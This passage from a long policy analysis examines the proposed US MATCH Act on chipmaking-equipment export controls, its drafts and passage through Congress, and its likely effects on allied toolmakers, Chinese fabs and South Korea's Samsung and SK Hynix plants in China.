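| Tools named outright | All immersion DUV machines, cryogenic etching tools, cobalt deposition tools and some others | None, but whole control categories and a class of lithography machines |
| Licence applications | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing at key fabs | Policy of denial | Licence required |
| Chinese chipmakers singled out | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC |
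| Existing foreign-owned fabs in China | Exempt | Exempt |
| Expiry | Five years | Five years |

The ordinary deadline became 240 days, the longest period possible under the first draft. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reports that lawmakers also dropped the blanket ban on cryogenic etching tools, which work at very low temperatures. The committee version covers immersion DUV machines and everything in 3B001, which includes deposition and etching tools, although the article concludes that only immersion DUV machines remained under a countrywide ban.

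For foreign-owned fabs, the two texts are nearly the same. A fab is exempt from the countrywide control if it existed on the day of enactment and the company that owns and operates it, and that company's ultimate parent, are still headquartered outside the countries of concern. Samsung's and SK Hynix's existing plants in China would qualify, but new plants would not, and an existing plant would lose the exemption if a Chinese company bought it. The bill does not make clear how officials would treat a new building on an existing site. The exemption does not remove the licence requirements that BIS already imposes on such fabs.

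The first draft also covered any facility owned, then or in the past, by a company that has a joint venture or research agreement with one of the listed Chinese companies, and this clause did not repeat the exemption for foreign owners. Read literally, it could have denied a foreign firm with a current research agreement with Huawei access to tools for its own fabs. The committee version removed the clause.

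The U.S. Senate's companion bill, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), also gave allies 150 days and allowed for an extension. ChinaTalk found it identical in substance to the House bill but milder in tone, with more about "positive incentives" for allies.

In June, Baumgartner filed another revision, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), to the annual defence bill. It kept the 240 days and the 60-day extension, but officials would have to consult allies when drawing up the lists, and they could send their certifications to Congress in confidence. The confidentiality could matter more than the consultation, because Japan and the Netherlands refused to publish their 2023 understanding for fear of Chinese retaliation. Under the June text, an ally could tighten its licensing without changing its published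 rules, and American officials could certify the result without telling Beijing.

### Passage through Congress

The bill had support from both parties from the start. The U.S. House record lists six Republican and five Democratic sponsors. Republican senators Pete Ricketts and Jim Risch introduced a Senate version on 13 April with Democrats Andy Kim and Chuck Schumer. On 22 April the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the House bill 36 to 8.

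Supporters of the MATCH Act then tried to add it to the National Defense Authorization Act, Congress's annual defence policy bill. In mid-July the press reported that senators planned to include it along with two bills on AI chips. China's embassy in Washington complained of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). American Compass, a conservative think tank, joined two other groups in a letter asking House leaders to accept all three measures. It described the MATCH text in the Senate package as stronger than the one the House committee had approved.

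The war with Iran made the defence bill itself hard to pass. Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version in July, and a week later the House passed its own by only 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*).

In November a scandal unrelated to chipmaking tools helped the bill. Jensen Huang, head of the AI chip firm Nvidia, resigned for 11 days after admitting to affairs, including one with a suspected Chinese spy whose company was under investigation for export control violations. Hindustan Times credits the scandal with bringing lawmakers of both parties behind bills that had stalled for more than a year. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the MATCH Act and the two AI chip bills in the final defence package. He was the last lawmaker whose consent the bills needed, according to Eastland's *US Congress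 moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to China*, a Bloomberg report based on anonymous sources.

As of 4 December congressional leaders had not released the final text, and neither chamber had voted on it. Eastland's sources said that the three bills had undergone "minimal changes". US officials would still negotiate with allies for a set period before applying American controls to foreign firms. The one reported change to the MATCH Act would require companies such as ASML to get American permission for servicing, instead of banning it. Hindustan Times reports that allies would have eight months, which matches the 240 days in the House committee's version. On deadlines and servicing, the current version looks closer to the committee's text than to the first draft. The reports do not identify the tools and Chinese companies it covers.

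Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the MATCH Act will probably become law if it stays in the bill. Party leaders were also considering combining the defence bill with a government funding bill so that both would pass, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*. If the president signed the defence bill in December 2026, allies would have until August 2027, or October with the extension.

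### Gaps and equal treatment

In *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2026), the sponsors argue that controls on named buyers let Chinese companies evade the rules through subsidiaries and front companies, and that allied firms sell and service tools that American firms may not. In the same document, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, which endorsed the bill, complains that foreign suppliers can "free ride, backfill, or slow-roll their alignment".

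Countrywide controls would deal with front companies better than any list of names can. The seller would not have to find out who was behind a new company in Shenzhen, because sales to any Chinese-owned fab would require a licence. Under a list, a buyer can acquire a lot of equipment before officials add it. BIS listed some Huawei-linked fabs only in December 2024, after they had become major customers of the toolmakers.

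Whether the argument about fairness to American firms holds depends on the tool. Lam and Applied Materials compete with Tokyo Electron in etching and deposition, so they have reason to complain when it can sell to a fab and they cannot. No American firm competes in lithography, so the argument does not apply there. The bill's largest effect on an allied company would probably be to stop ASML from selling older immersion machines, which has to be justified on security grounds.

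American toolmakers would also lose sales they can make now. In October 2023 BIS moved to case-by-case review for listed tools going to fabs that make only older chips. The committee version would restore a presumption of denial for these tools. Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron both earn a larger share of their revenue in China than ASML does, according to Hindustan Times. The bill would therefore put American and Japanese firms in the same position mainly by reducing the sales of both.

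European politicians object that Washington lets its own companies sell AI chips to China. The AI Overwatch Act, another bill in the same package, would partly address this complaint. Eastland reports that the bill would stop American firms from selling China chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell processors for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would bind the allies for much longer, five years. If Congress passed the MATCH Act without the AI Overwatch Act, the complaint would be as strong as before.

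### Repairs and spare parts

According to ChinaTalk, the bill's limits on servicing could have the largest effect. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at Chinese fabs to maintain and calibrate machines and replace worn parts, and a fab loses money whenever a tool stands idle. Some experts believe that all of China's advanced lithography and etching tools would stop working within a year if the two companies withdrew. American toolmakers need a licence to do this work in advanced Chinese fabs, but their foreign competitors do not.

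ChinaTalk also estimates that allied companies earn as much as 25 per cent of their income from servicing in China. That is too high for ASML this year, because its entire Chinese business, including new machines, makes up about 20 per cent of its revenue. The competitive disadvantage is real, but smaller than the estimate suggests.

Chinese fabs might manage without foreign companies better than the one-year estimate implies. Most of the engineers who maintain ASML and Tokyo Electron machines in China are Chinese, hired locally or through subcontractors. If the two firms left, fabs could employ the same people at higher pay, though some specialised work depends on engineers from abroad.

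Parts would be harder to replace. The excimer laser that produces the light in a DUV machine wears out, and it usually comes from Cymer, which ASML owns, or Gigaphoton of Japan. ChinaTalk thinks the bill is too vague to settle whether these suppliers could keep delivering. The committee version is clearer about key fabs, since it presumes denial of export licences for anything under American jurisdiction going there, which would include almost any laser with a chip in it. Enforcement is less certain, and ChinaTalk expects the administration to do the bare minimum. Beijing RSLaser might supply replacements, and there is a large trade in unauthorised copies of parts.

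SMIC's record also gives some reason to doubt that Chinese fabs would soon stop production. SMIC was still making AI processors in 2026, although American firms have needed licences to service tools in advanced Chinese fabs since October 2022. This is only partial evidence, because Dutch and Japanese engineers stayed, and some of them may have been maintaining the most important machines. ChinaTalk admits that "no one has an understanding of how it will play out".

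A ban might also give away technology. Lithos Graphein, a pseudonymous lithography veteran quoted by Hindustan Times, thinks fabs would probably hand ASML's machines over to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese company that hopes to build its own. Aishengna could hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and study their data. A Chinese fab that let someone dismantle a machine today would risk losing ASML's support for the rest, but that risk would disappear once ASML had left.

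Replacing the ban with a licence requirement keeps that incentive in place, provided that Washington grants some licences. The committee version does not specify how officials should judge applications. Officials need only certify each year that American and allied licences for servicing "are reviewed under the same standard". This could mean that both governments apply the same test, or that both apply the presumption of denial in the preceding clause. On the stricter reading, allied toolmakers would have gained very little from the change.

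### Chinese toolmakers and older chips

Critics expect the bill to help the Chinese toolmakers it is meant to hold back. Bernstein estimates that Chinese suppliers' share of equipment sales in China has already risen from under a tenth in 2021 to more than a quarter. A fab that cannot buy a foreign tool has to buy a Chinese one, which gives the Chinese maker the money and practice it needs to improve. Foreign toolmakers would lose some of the income that funds their research.

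This argument is strongest for etching and deposition. ChinaTalk judges that Chinese tools in both fields are at or near the standard that advanced chips require, though they may process wafers more slowly, and their makers could not quickly replace all of Tokyo Electron's machines. In lithography, Chinese fabs have almost no alternative suppliers. SMEE is the leading Chinese maker, but Tom's Hardware found no confirmation that any fab was using its most advanced scanner in production. If Chinese firms can build only about 20 immersion machines in 2027, as they reportedly plan, a ban would leave fabs short of machines for years.

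The bill would therefore hurt China most in lithography, where American toolmakers have no sales to protect. American toolmakers have a better claim to equal treatment in etching and deposition, but there the bill would do more to help Chinese competitors.

Supporters can reply that China would pursue self-sufficiency anyway, as Allen argued about the earlier controls. The bill also tries to slow Chinese toolmakers directly. Because their plants count as key fabs, the presumption of denial would apply to the foreign parts they buy. Sellers in the United States already need licences to send them listed parts, so the bill would mainly affect Japanese and European suppliers. Restricting parts would probably slow Chinese toolmakers more than banning finished machines, which increases demand for Chinese ones.

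Under the first draft, whether a tool counted as a chokepoint depended on whether China could make it on the day of enactment, so it would have stayed a chokepoint even after Chinese firms had learned to make it. The committee version has no such date, so officials could drop tools that China has learned to make, as BIS did with plasma etching machines in 2015 because they were available elsewhere. But officials could not drop the control categories that the bill names, whatever China learns to make.

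The effect on ordinary chips is harder to judge. Hindustan Times warns that China, which makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, could not expand that output without new machines. It says supplies of older memory chips would also tighten when the industry is counting on new Chinese production to bring down soaring prices. A ban on new machines would not by itself reduce what existing fabs make, so buyers would face slower growth in supply. If the servicing limits forced machines already in use to shut down, the shortage would be worse.

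Not all of the bill's supporters regard more Chinese production as a benefit. In the senators' announcement, Schumer presented the bill as a response to China's work towards "global domination of the chips industry". A carmaker worried about next year's prices and a senator worried about dependence on Chinese chips can agree on the bill's likely effect and still disagree about whether to pass it.

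The waiting period also gives Chinese fabs time to stockpile equipment, as they have done whenever they expected tighter rules. The bill requires officials to report on how they would prevent this during an extension. The Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimated that Chinese-owned fabs imported 89 of ASML's NXT:1980i machines in 2025. At that rate, they would receive about 37 in 150 days and 59 in 240, so the longer deadline would let in about 22 more of this model alone. The Dutch government could prevent this by refusing licences, but it has less reason to act quickly if it opposes the bill.

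### The president's room to bargain

ChinaTalk counts it as an advantage that a future president could not include chipmaking tools in a deal with Beijing. The Trump administration has changed its mind about AI chips more than once, and under the bill it could not offer China easier access to listed tools in return for, say, rare earths or a trade agreement. Losing that option is a drawback if export controls are also meant to provide leverage, but not if they serve mainly to keep technology from the Chinese military, because selling the tools would defeat that purpose.

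The bill would limit discretion less than some descriptions suggest. Tom's Hardware reports that writing restrictions on Chinese firms into law would remove the executive's freedom to approve licences. That was nearly true of the first draft, which set a policy of denial, but under the committee version officials could still approve an unusual application, decide which further tools are chokepoints, and judge whether an ally's system has the same practical effect as the American one. An administration that wanted to avoid a quarrel with the Dutch could interpret that last test generously, though it would have to defend its judgement to Congress. Companies could do little about an unfavourable decision, since the bill adopts the part of existing export law that shields such decisions from most court review.

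The bill could help American negotiators with allies by limiting the president's discretion. A threat to use the foreign direct product rule is weak if the other side thinks the president will withdraw it to preserve good relations. Under the bill, the controls would follow by law, so a negotiator could tell the Dutch that the choice was no longer his. In the earlier example, the bill would remove most of country B's gain from staying out, because A would block exports of B's machines whether or not B agreed.

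The Dutch faced a similar choice over ASML's two older immersion models, and they adopted the control themselves ten months after BIS claimed the right to license some of those sales. BIS's request covered only those two machines and only advanced fabs. Under the MATCH Act, the United States would ask several governments at once for a countrywide control and much more, within eight months. Negotiators would also have less room to compromise. They could not accept 80 per cent of what they had asked for, as Linder in effect did with the Swiss in 1951, unless officials were willing to call it equivalent.

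### Other ways to align controls

Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, wants allied controls to be coordinated rather than imposed, according to tv3.lt's *ES ragina JAV neriboti ASML įrangos eksporto į Kiniją*. The bill already contains parts of some possible approaches to coordination.

Washington could control components instead of finished machines. An American supplier of light sources or chucks would need a licence if its part was going into a machine for China. This would be a narrower legal claim than saying that a Dutch machine falls under American law because of a chip inside it, since the United States would be regulating American goods and the firms that export them. Washington could still block the Dutch machine if ASML could not easily replace the part. The value of the American content would no longer matter, whereas in 2019 it apparently prevented the United States from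 vetoing the EUV sale.

Component controls give foreign toolmakers a reason to replace their American suppliers. American firms warned after October 2022 of customers "designing out" their parts. A control limited to parts for Chinese toolmakers would avoid much of this problem, because ASML and Tokyo Electron would have no reason to leave theirs. They would also benefit, because the control would slow their future competitors. But it would not stop Chinese fabs from buying more immersion machines, which the bill's sponsors most want to prevent.

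Compensation would deal directly with the allies' lost sales. Under the committee version, officials would report on "any additional incentives needed", but the bill provides no money. The sums would be large. ASML sold machines worth $27.5 billion in 2025. If these sales grow by about 36 per cent in 2026, as the company expects its total revenue to do, and a fifth of them go to China, its Chinese customers will buy roughly $7.5 billion of machines, plus servicing. The bill would not end all of those sales, but Tokyo Electron and the smaller Japanese firms would also have claims, and American toolmakers would ask why Congress was paying their competitors and not them.

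Governments have usually compensated one another in other ways. Sweden got its radar stations, Switzerland got a better chance of American export licences, and in the 1980s cooperating countries got easier access to American technology. A modern equivalent might be a lasting exemption from American jurisdiction for countries that comply. The bill offers a weak form of this, because Commerce may lift its controls but must keep checking the ally's licensing. A firmer promise would be worth more to the Dutch, and the United States would lose nothing by it unless the Dutch broke the agreement.

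The supplier countries could also form a new group of four or five governments for chipmaking equipment, with a common control list and written rules for handling licences, including a shared standard for refusing them. The Wassenaar Arrangement cannot do this while Russia can veto additions to its list. Each member of the new group would have a say in what to control. South Korean officials wanted to join CoCom for that reason in 1990, when Washington was offering them a bilateral memorandum.

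Such a group would need a way to settle disagreements. CoCom decided by unanimity and took ten years to settle a dispute about computers. Majority voting would be faster, but the Netherlands could be outvoted and have to restrict its most important company. A formal agreement would also be public, which Japan and the Netherlands avoided in 2023. Eight months is very little time to negotiate one, though the bill's deadline might persuade governments to start.

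## South Korea: chip factories in China and yearly permission from Washington

South Korea would have the least equipment to withhold of the governments that might join such a group. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *더 강해진 미 대중 반도체 수출통제 법안…동맹국에 ‘수출통제 일치’ 요구*, an April 2026 article on the MATCH Act, notes that the country is not a main producer of the tools the bill covers. Its two big chipmakers, Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix, buy those tools and use many of them in fabs they own in China. A rule that keeps American, Dutch and Japanese equipment out of China therefore affects them as well as their Chinese competitors, unless Washington makes an exception.

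The United States can limit what South Korean fabs in China receive without Seoul's agreement, because those fabs depend heavily on American machines and BIS can refuse to license the exports. By contrast, American officials had to persuade the Dutch and Japanese governments to stop their own firms from selling certain chipmaking equipment to China. Since 2022 the main question between Washington and Seoul has been how much American equipment Samsung and SK Hynix may bring into China, and for how long.

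### The three fabs

Samsung makes NAND storage memory in Xi'an. SK Hynix makes DRAM, or working memory, in Wuxi and NAND in Dalian. It acquired the Dalian fab in 2021 when it bought Intel's NAND business, which its American subsidiary, Solidigm, now runs. Solidigm has no other fab.

| Site | Owner | Product | Share of the owner's output of that product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi'an | Samsung | NAND | About 40% |
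| Wuxi | SK Hynix | DRAM | About 40% |
| Dalian | SK Hynix (Solidigm) | NAND | About 20% |

The SK Hynix figures come from Blocks and Files' *US clamps down on Samsung, SK hynix fabs in China* (2025), and the Samsung figures come from *Samsung, SK Hynix upgrading China plants to make more advanced chips*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times (October 2026). Other estimates differ somewhat. TechSpot's *Samsung and SK Hynix suffer significant blow to their chipmaking activities* gives Samsung's share as a third. In April 2023, South China Morning Post's *Chip maker SK Hynix to complete plant construction* reported that Wuxi accounted for about half of SK Hynix's DRAM and roughly 15 per cent of the world's.

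Both NAND fabs count as advanced under the American definition, which starts at 128 layers. Dalian makes 192-layer chips, and Xi'an makes chips with about 200 layers. Since October 2022, American suppliers have therefore needed some form of permission to send these fabs anything used to make chips, including spare parts. SK Hynix needed an exemption for Wuxi too.

Permission to keep a memory fab running is worth much less if it doesn't cover upgrades. Each added layer puts more storage on a chip, which lowers the cost per bit. SK Hynix already sells 321-layer chips, so a fab that stays at 192 layers will eventually cost more to run than its output can earn. Samsung could move some production to its NAND plants in South Korea, though Blocks and Files expects that to cost billions of dollars. Solidigm would have to build a new fab, for an estimated $10 billion to $20 billion.

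### From waivers to yearly licences

When BIS restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, it gave Samsung, SK Hynix and the Taiwanese firm TSMC one-year authorisations to keep importing American equipment for their fabs there. Intel received a similar authorisation for its Dalian plant, where it continued to make chips until the plant's sale to SK Hynix closed.

In March 2023 Chinese regulators opened a cybersecurity review of Micron, the American memory maker. According to a Financial Times report summarised by the South China Morning Post, American officials asked Seoul that spring to press its chipmakers not to fill the gap if Beijing banned Micron's products. This was a request not to backfill, although Beijing would have created the gap. Samsung and SK Hynix held waivers that were due to expire in October, which gave them a strong reason not to annoy Washington.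 There is no public evidence that American officials tied the two matters together.

In October 2023 BIS replaced the waivers with validated end-user status, which had no expiry date. Under this programme, created in 2007, suppliers can ship approved goods, software and technology to a named plant without a licence for each shipment. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and other departments decides which plants qualify. KBS World's *AS Izinkan Pasokan Peralatan Chip Ke Pabrik Samsung Dan SK Hynix* reports that Samsung and SK Hynix were relieved because the change removed the uncertainty over their production in China.

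The Trump administration withdrew this authorization less than two years later. On 29 August 2025, shortly after President Trump met South Korea's new president, Lee Jae-myung, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced it was closing a "Biden-era loophole". Its *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) removed the companies running all three fabs from the list, effective 31 December. BIS said it intended to license what the companies needed to operate their existing fabs but would not license more capacity or better technology. On the next trading day, SK Hynix's shares fell by 4.8 per cent and Samsung's by 3 per cent.

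BIS justified the change as a matter of fairness, writing in *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025) that "No U.S.-owned fab has this privilege." Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, added that he wanted to close loopholes that put American companies at a disadvantage. But Micron, the American firm that competes most directly with the two South Korean companies, makes its memory wafers outside China, so the exemption gave the South Korean companies no advantage over an American memory fab there. Washington's change left American toolmakers worse off and gave a foreign competitor an opportunity to backfill, because Lam Research now needed an American licence to send an etching machine to Xi'an, while Tokyo Electron generally did not need one for a machine it shipped from Japan.

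A better argument for revocation is that American officials had no occasion to object as the fabs improved under standing permission. If the aim is to limit advanced chipmaking in China, whoever owns the fabs, open-ended permission works against it.

BIS expected the change to produce 1,000 more licence applications a year and estimated that they would take 495 hours in total, or just under half an hour each. That estimate leaves out disruption to production, which the industry feared delays and refusals would cause, according to Segye Ilbo's *삼성·SK, 中공장 반도체 장비 반입 ‘숨통’*. During the 120 days before the revocation took effect, the two sides reached a compromise under which BIS would approve a company's equipment plan for a year at a time instead of judging each shipment. By 30 December, a day before the old status ended, both firms reportedly had their approvals for 2026.

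The annual licences cover set quantities of equipment and allow the firms to replace machines but not to expand or upgrade. In practice officials seem to have been more flexible about upgrades. Reuters reported in October 2026 that, according to one source, SK Hynix was authorised to make chips of up to 240 layers at Dalian, where it now makes 192-layer chips. It also reported on a Samsung project to convert Xi'an to 286-layer chips, with a target of 5,000 wafers a month in December 2026 and 40,000 a month a year later. Both companies confirmed that upgrades were under way and said they were consulting Washington closely. Samsung added that its upgrade complied with American rules and did not expand capacity. When Reuters asked BIS about the approvals, BIS referred it to the 2025 statement, which ruled out upgrades.

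Reuters could not establish which licences the companies had, so the evidence for this flexibility comes from anonymous sources and the two companies' statements. The two positions may be compatible, because a chipmaker that replaces a worn-out etching machine with the current model can call it maintenance, even if the new machine can etch through more layers. American officials may have accepted better machines as replacements while still limiting the number of wafers a fab can process.

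No one has announced a decision on the licences for 2027. Talks were still under way on 1 December 2026, according to Edaily's *반도체 장비 반입 진통에 美통제법까지…삼성·SK '中리스크' 겹겹* (2026). The companies secured their 2026 approvals only at the end of the previous December, so this is not alarming in itself. But a one-year licence suits a chip fab poorly. Samsung plans to produce eight times as many 286-layer wafers at the end of 2027 as at the end of 2026, and for most of that increase it may need American machines covered by a licence that has not yet been issued.

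### Dalian and the plant in New York

SK Hynix also wants to fill an empty cleanroom (the dust-free hall that holds a fab's machines) at a second Dalian plant. This request became the most serious dispute of 2026 because the company linked it to an investment the Trump administration wanted. Solidigm was planning two NAND fabs in Marcy, in upstate New York, for about $45 billion, a total that might eventually have reached $100 billion. According to The Korea Times' *SK hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026), a Reuters story, the company said it needed to make more and better NAND in Dalian to stay competitive and to help pay for the American fabs.

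Solidigm's executives met Commerce Department officials nearly ten times from late August. In a meeting at the end of October, Kessler still held that American tools should not go to China to upgrade or expand a fab. The department did not formally refuse the licence. The Dutch government had similarly left ASML's EUV application undecided after 2019.

The two sides disagreed about what counts as expansion. SK Hynix argued that it would be installing machines in an existing hall, not building a new one, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion* (2026). This argument is weak under BIS's 2025 statement that it would not license anything that expanded capacity. A fab's capacity is the number of wafers it can process, and adding machines to an empty hall increases that number. The company had a better case for a bargain in which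 the United States would accept more storage-chip production in China in return for two large fabs on its own soil.

Washington's other negotiations help explain its reluctance. If Commerce had let a South Korean firm expand in China because the firm was investing in New York, the Dutch could have concluded that companies could negotiate American security limits by spending enough in the United States. Leland Miller, a member of a congressional commission on China, told Reuters that nothing would go forward "without a green light from the White House".

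New York officials announced on 4 December 2026 that Solidigm had dropped the project, according to another Reuters story, *SK Hynix drops plans for US$45 billion chip factory in New York*, published in The Straits Times. A spokesperson for the state's governor blamed the Trump administration for failing to "clear a path". The licences for Dalian were still pending that day. Anthony Picente, who heads the county government, also mentioned a federal tax credit that was about to expire, and another source cited the weakening market. NAND prices fell across all product lines in November, and the research firm TrendForce expects supply to exceed demand in 2027. SK Hynix had already paused a plan to list Solidigm on the stock market, which would have been another way to raise the money.

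Export controls therefore don't fully explain why New York lost the factory. Solidigm had made the project conditional on the licences, so the missing approval was enough to stop it, but falling prices and a suspended stock-market listing also gave the company reasons to pull out. The financing argument is also hard to test. SK Hynix was earning record profits in 2026 but also had large investments to make in South Korea, and it has not published figures showing how much Dalian would have contributed.

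In 1951 Washington let Sweden keep selling bearings to Poland because the United States could not replace Sweden's supply of Polish coal. In 2026 Washington risked losing the New York fabs, but it could do without them and kept the restriction. Lee (2026) argues in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* that two American aims, bringing chip production to the United States and limiting it in China, conflict because both depend on the same few companies. They do conflict when a company uses profits from its Chinese factories to pay for American ones, but the conflict would be smaller for a firm that could finance an American fab from profits earned elsewhere.

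### Subsidies, AI memory and chips made to order

American subsidies also limit what the two companies can do in China. The CHIPS Act of 2022, which funds chip production in the United States, requires recipients to accept limits on expanding advanced chip production in China for ten years. KBS World noted in October 2023 that these limits stayed in force when the companies received validated end-user status. Unlike export controls, the limits are contractual, so they apply even if BIS changes its licensing policy or the company finds a non-American supplier for its tools. Samsung accepted them in return for an award for its Texas fabs, and SK Hynix did so for a packaging plant in Indiana. A South Korean firm that declined the subsidy would avoid these limits but still need the licences.

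BIS's December 2024 controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) affect what the companies make at home. HBM is made of stacked DRAM chips, which give an AI processor fast access to large amounts of data. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it.

Samsung and SK Hynix lost Chinese customers through these controls, but they had no practical way to refuse because BIS could cut off the equipment their South Korean fabs run on. The loss probably hurt them less than a limit on a fab would have. Demand for AI processors outside China was growing fast, and The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang's potential exit casts shadow over Korea's AI road map* (2026) describes both firms as key memory suppliers to Nvidia and SK Hynix as an especially close partner. They can sell the memory that Chinese firms cannot buy to other customers, much as ASML could find another buyer for the EUV machine it never shipped.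 Micron is under the same restriction, so Washington did not favour its own manufacturer here.

Samsung also runs a foundry business, which makes chips that other companies design, and American rules interrupted some of that work in November 2026. *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단* (박, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that Samsung and TSMC had told Chinese customers they would pause some shipments until Washington licensed them. Some Chinese firms had been able to avoid the licence requirement if an independent packaging or testing company confirmed that their chip fell outside the controls. BIS restricted that exemption in a rule announced on 16 November and effective three days later. Samsung's Chinese customers include ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and the AI chip unit of the search company Baidu. The report does not establish how many chips Samsung held back. An industry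 source expected Washington to license ordinary smartphone chips after some delay.

### How Seoul hedges

South Korea has publicly sided with the United States where it has little to lose by doing so. It is a member of Pax Silica, an initiative on AI and chip supply chains that the State Department launched in December 2025, and sent a vice foreign minister, Kim Jin-a, to its second summit in Washington in June 2026. The following month the government declined China's invitation to send senior officials to an AI conference in Shanghai, but it helped eight South Korean companies show their products in China, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. push to tighten chip restrictions on China*. South Korea has also widened its espionage law to cover spying for other foreign countries. The law used to punish spying only for an enemy state, in practice North Korea. The change helps protect American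 technology in South Korean fabs, but it also protects Samsung's and SK Hynix's secrets from Chinese competitors, so Seoul had reason to make it without any American request.

The South Korean government has not simply copied American controls on China into its own law. This affects South Korean companies that sell chipmaking tools and parts to Chinese fabs. Because BIS did not exempt South Korea from its December 2024 controls, a South Korean toolmaker needs an American licence to send China most tools useful only for advanced chips, while Tokyo Electron can ship such a tool from Japan under a Japanese licence.

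South Korea could take over the licensing by adopting equivalent controls, as the Netherlands did for two ASML machines in 2024, but it may have good reason not to. As long as Washington makes the decisions, Seoul can tell Beijing that it has restricted nothing itself. This puts South Korean toolmakers at a disadvantage, because they have to apply to a foreign office while their Japanese competitors do not. The Dutch government had a stronger reason to take over licensing, because ASML matters far more to the Dutch economy than any single toolmaker does to South Korea's.

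The South Korean government has worked behind the scenes to help SK Hynix get equipment for its Dalian factory. It has avoided a public quarrel with Washington, although Chinese state media would welcome one. Within days of the first reports about Dalian, the state-run Global Times urged South Korean chipmakers to resist American pressure.

Samsung and SK Hynix may be hedging against the loss of American tools. In August 2026 Reuters reported that both had begun testing etching machines from AMEC, a Shanghai toolmaker, about two years earlier, when they were unsure whether Washington would keep letting them import American equipment. Three people familiar with the matter said the firms wanted Chinese suppliers as a backup for maintaining and upgrading existing lines, not for expansion. Samsung denied testing AMEC equipment for its China factory or considering doing so, and SK Hynix denied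 testing AMEC tools for use in China. The denials do not rule out tests for use elsewhere, but the report relies on unnamed sources and neither firm has decided to deploy the machines.

If the report is accurate, the tests weaken American leverage over the fabs. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in 2020 because no foundry could run without American tools. AMEC sells etching tools, for which Samsung and SK Hynix depend heavily on Lam and Applied Materials. Chinese machines can cost 20 to 30 per cent less than comparable foreign ones, according to Dan Hutcheson of TechInsights. Approval from either company would also help AMEC win customers elsewhere. American restrictions on an ally's firms would then have created demand for a Chinese toolmaker.

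The firms could not rely heavily on Chinese tools soon. Chinese toolmakers still trail in advanced lithography and some inspection machines, and a chipmaker can take a long time to approve a new tool for production. Reuters also mentions possible political pressure from Washington, which still licenses everything else the fabs need. For now, the Chinese tools are probably most useful as a backup in case Washington suddenly refuses to allow parts and repairs.

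### The MATCH Act seen from South Korea

The MATCH Act would harm the South Korean companies most if its final text treated their fabs in China like Chinese-owned ones. The House versions exempt existing foreign-owned fabs, but The Korea Times points out that the clause refers only to exports and may not cover repairs, calibration and software updates. Because the committee version requires American licences for servicing at key fabs, an ASML engineer might need American permission to repair a lithography machine in Wuxi.

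Kwon Seok-joon, a professor of chemical engineering at Sungkyunkwan University, expects the act to affect South Korean companies more directly than the other bills before Congress would. He warned in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Jensen Huang spy scandal fuels push for tougher U.S. chip curbs* that narrowing the exemption could block even the maintenance of existing machines. He wants Seoul to act before Congress settles the text. In November, diplomatic sources told the same newspaper that the government had not yet taken concrete steps because the legislation still had some way to go.

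Even a generous exemption would make the fabs harder to sell, because it would lapse if a Chinese company bought them. A Chinese buyer of SK Hynix's Dalian plant, for example, could not supply it as easily. In 2023 SK Hynix denied reports that it was considering selling the plant. The president would keep some freedom to bargain, because the exempt fabs would still need BIS licences. A later administration could approve licences for Dalian in exchange for investment in the United States, but it could no longer offer Beijing tools for SMIC in exchange for concessions.

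But the bill would also slow the two companies' fast-growing Chinese competitors, CXMT in DRAM and YMTC in NAND. *삼성·SK, 美 매치법에 中공장 부담···CXMT·YMTC 추격은 제동* (고, 2026) reports that the South Korean industry expects to keep its market position longer if the bill delays the Chinese companies' expansion. The table's figures for NAND sales in China come from the research firm Omdia.

| Supplier | Share in 2025 | Share in April–June 2026 |
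|---|---|---|
| YMTC | 28% | 38.5% |
| Samsung | 36% | 33.5% |
| SK Hynix | 20% | 17% |

YMTC gained 10.5 percentage points while Samsung and SK Hynix together lost 5.5, so almost half of YMTC's gain came from other suppliers. The licensing problems at Xi'an and Dalian probably explain part of the South Korean losses, but they cannot explain why the other suppliers lost about as much, unless those firms had trouble of their own. A quarter is a short period to compare with a year, but a rise this large is unlikely to be only seasonal.

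The timing would also suit the two companies. A NAND surplus is forecast for 2027, and they would benefit if YMTC could not add production as planned, while carmakers and phone makers would pay more for chips.

South Korea's toolmakers would gain less. If Seoul failed to adopt matching controls by the bill's deadline, Washington would extend its own controls to South Korean exports, many of which it already licenses. This threat is therefore weaker for Seoul than for Tokyo or The Hague, which would lose control over their firms' sales. The bill's controls would still be stricter than the present ones.

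### Free-riding and the cost to South Korea

An American critic can reasonably argue that South Korea free-rides. For three years its firms brought American tools into their advanced fabs in China on terms that Chinese chipmakers could not get. These firms also benefit when Washington holds back CXMT and YMTC, while American, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers lose sales. The South Korean government has avoided passing controls that would make it a target for Chinese retaliation.

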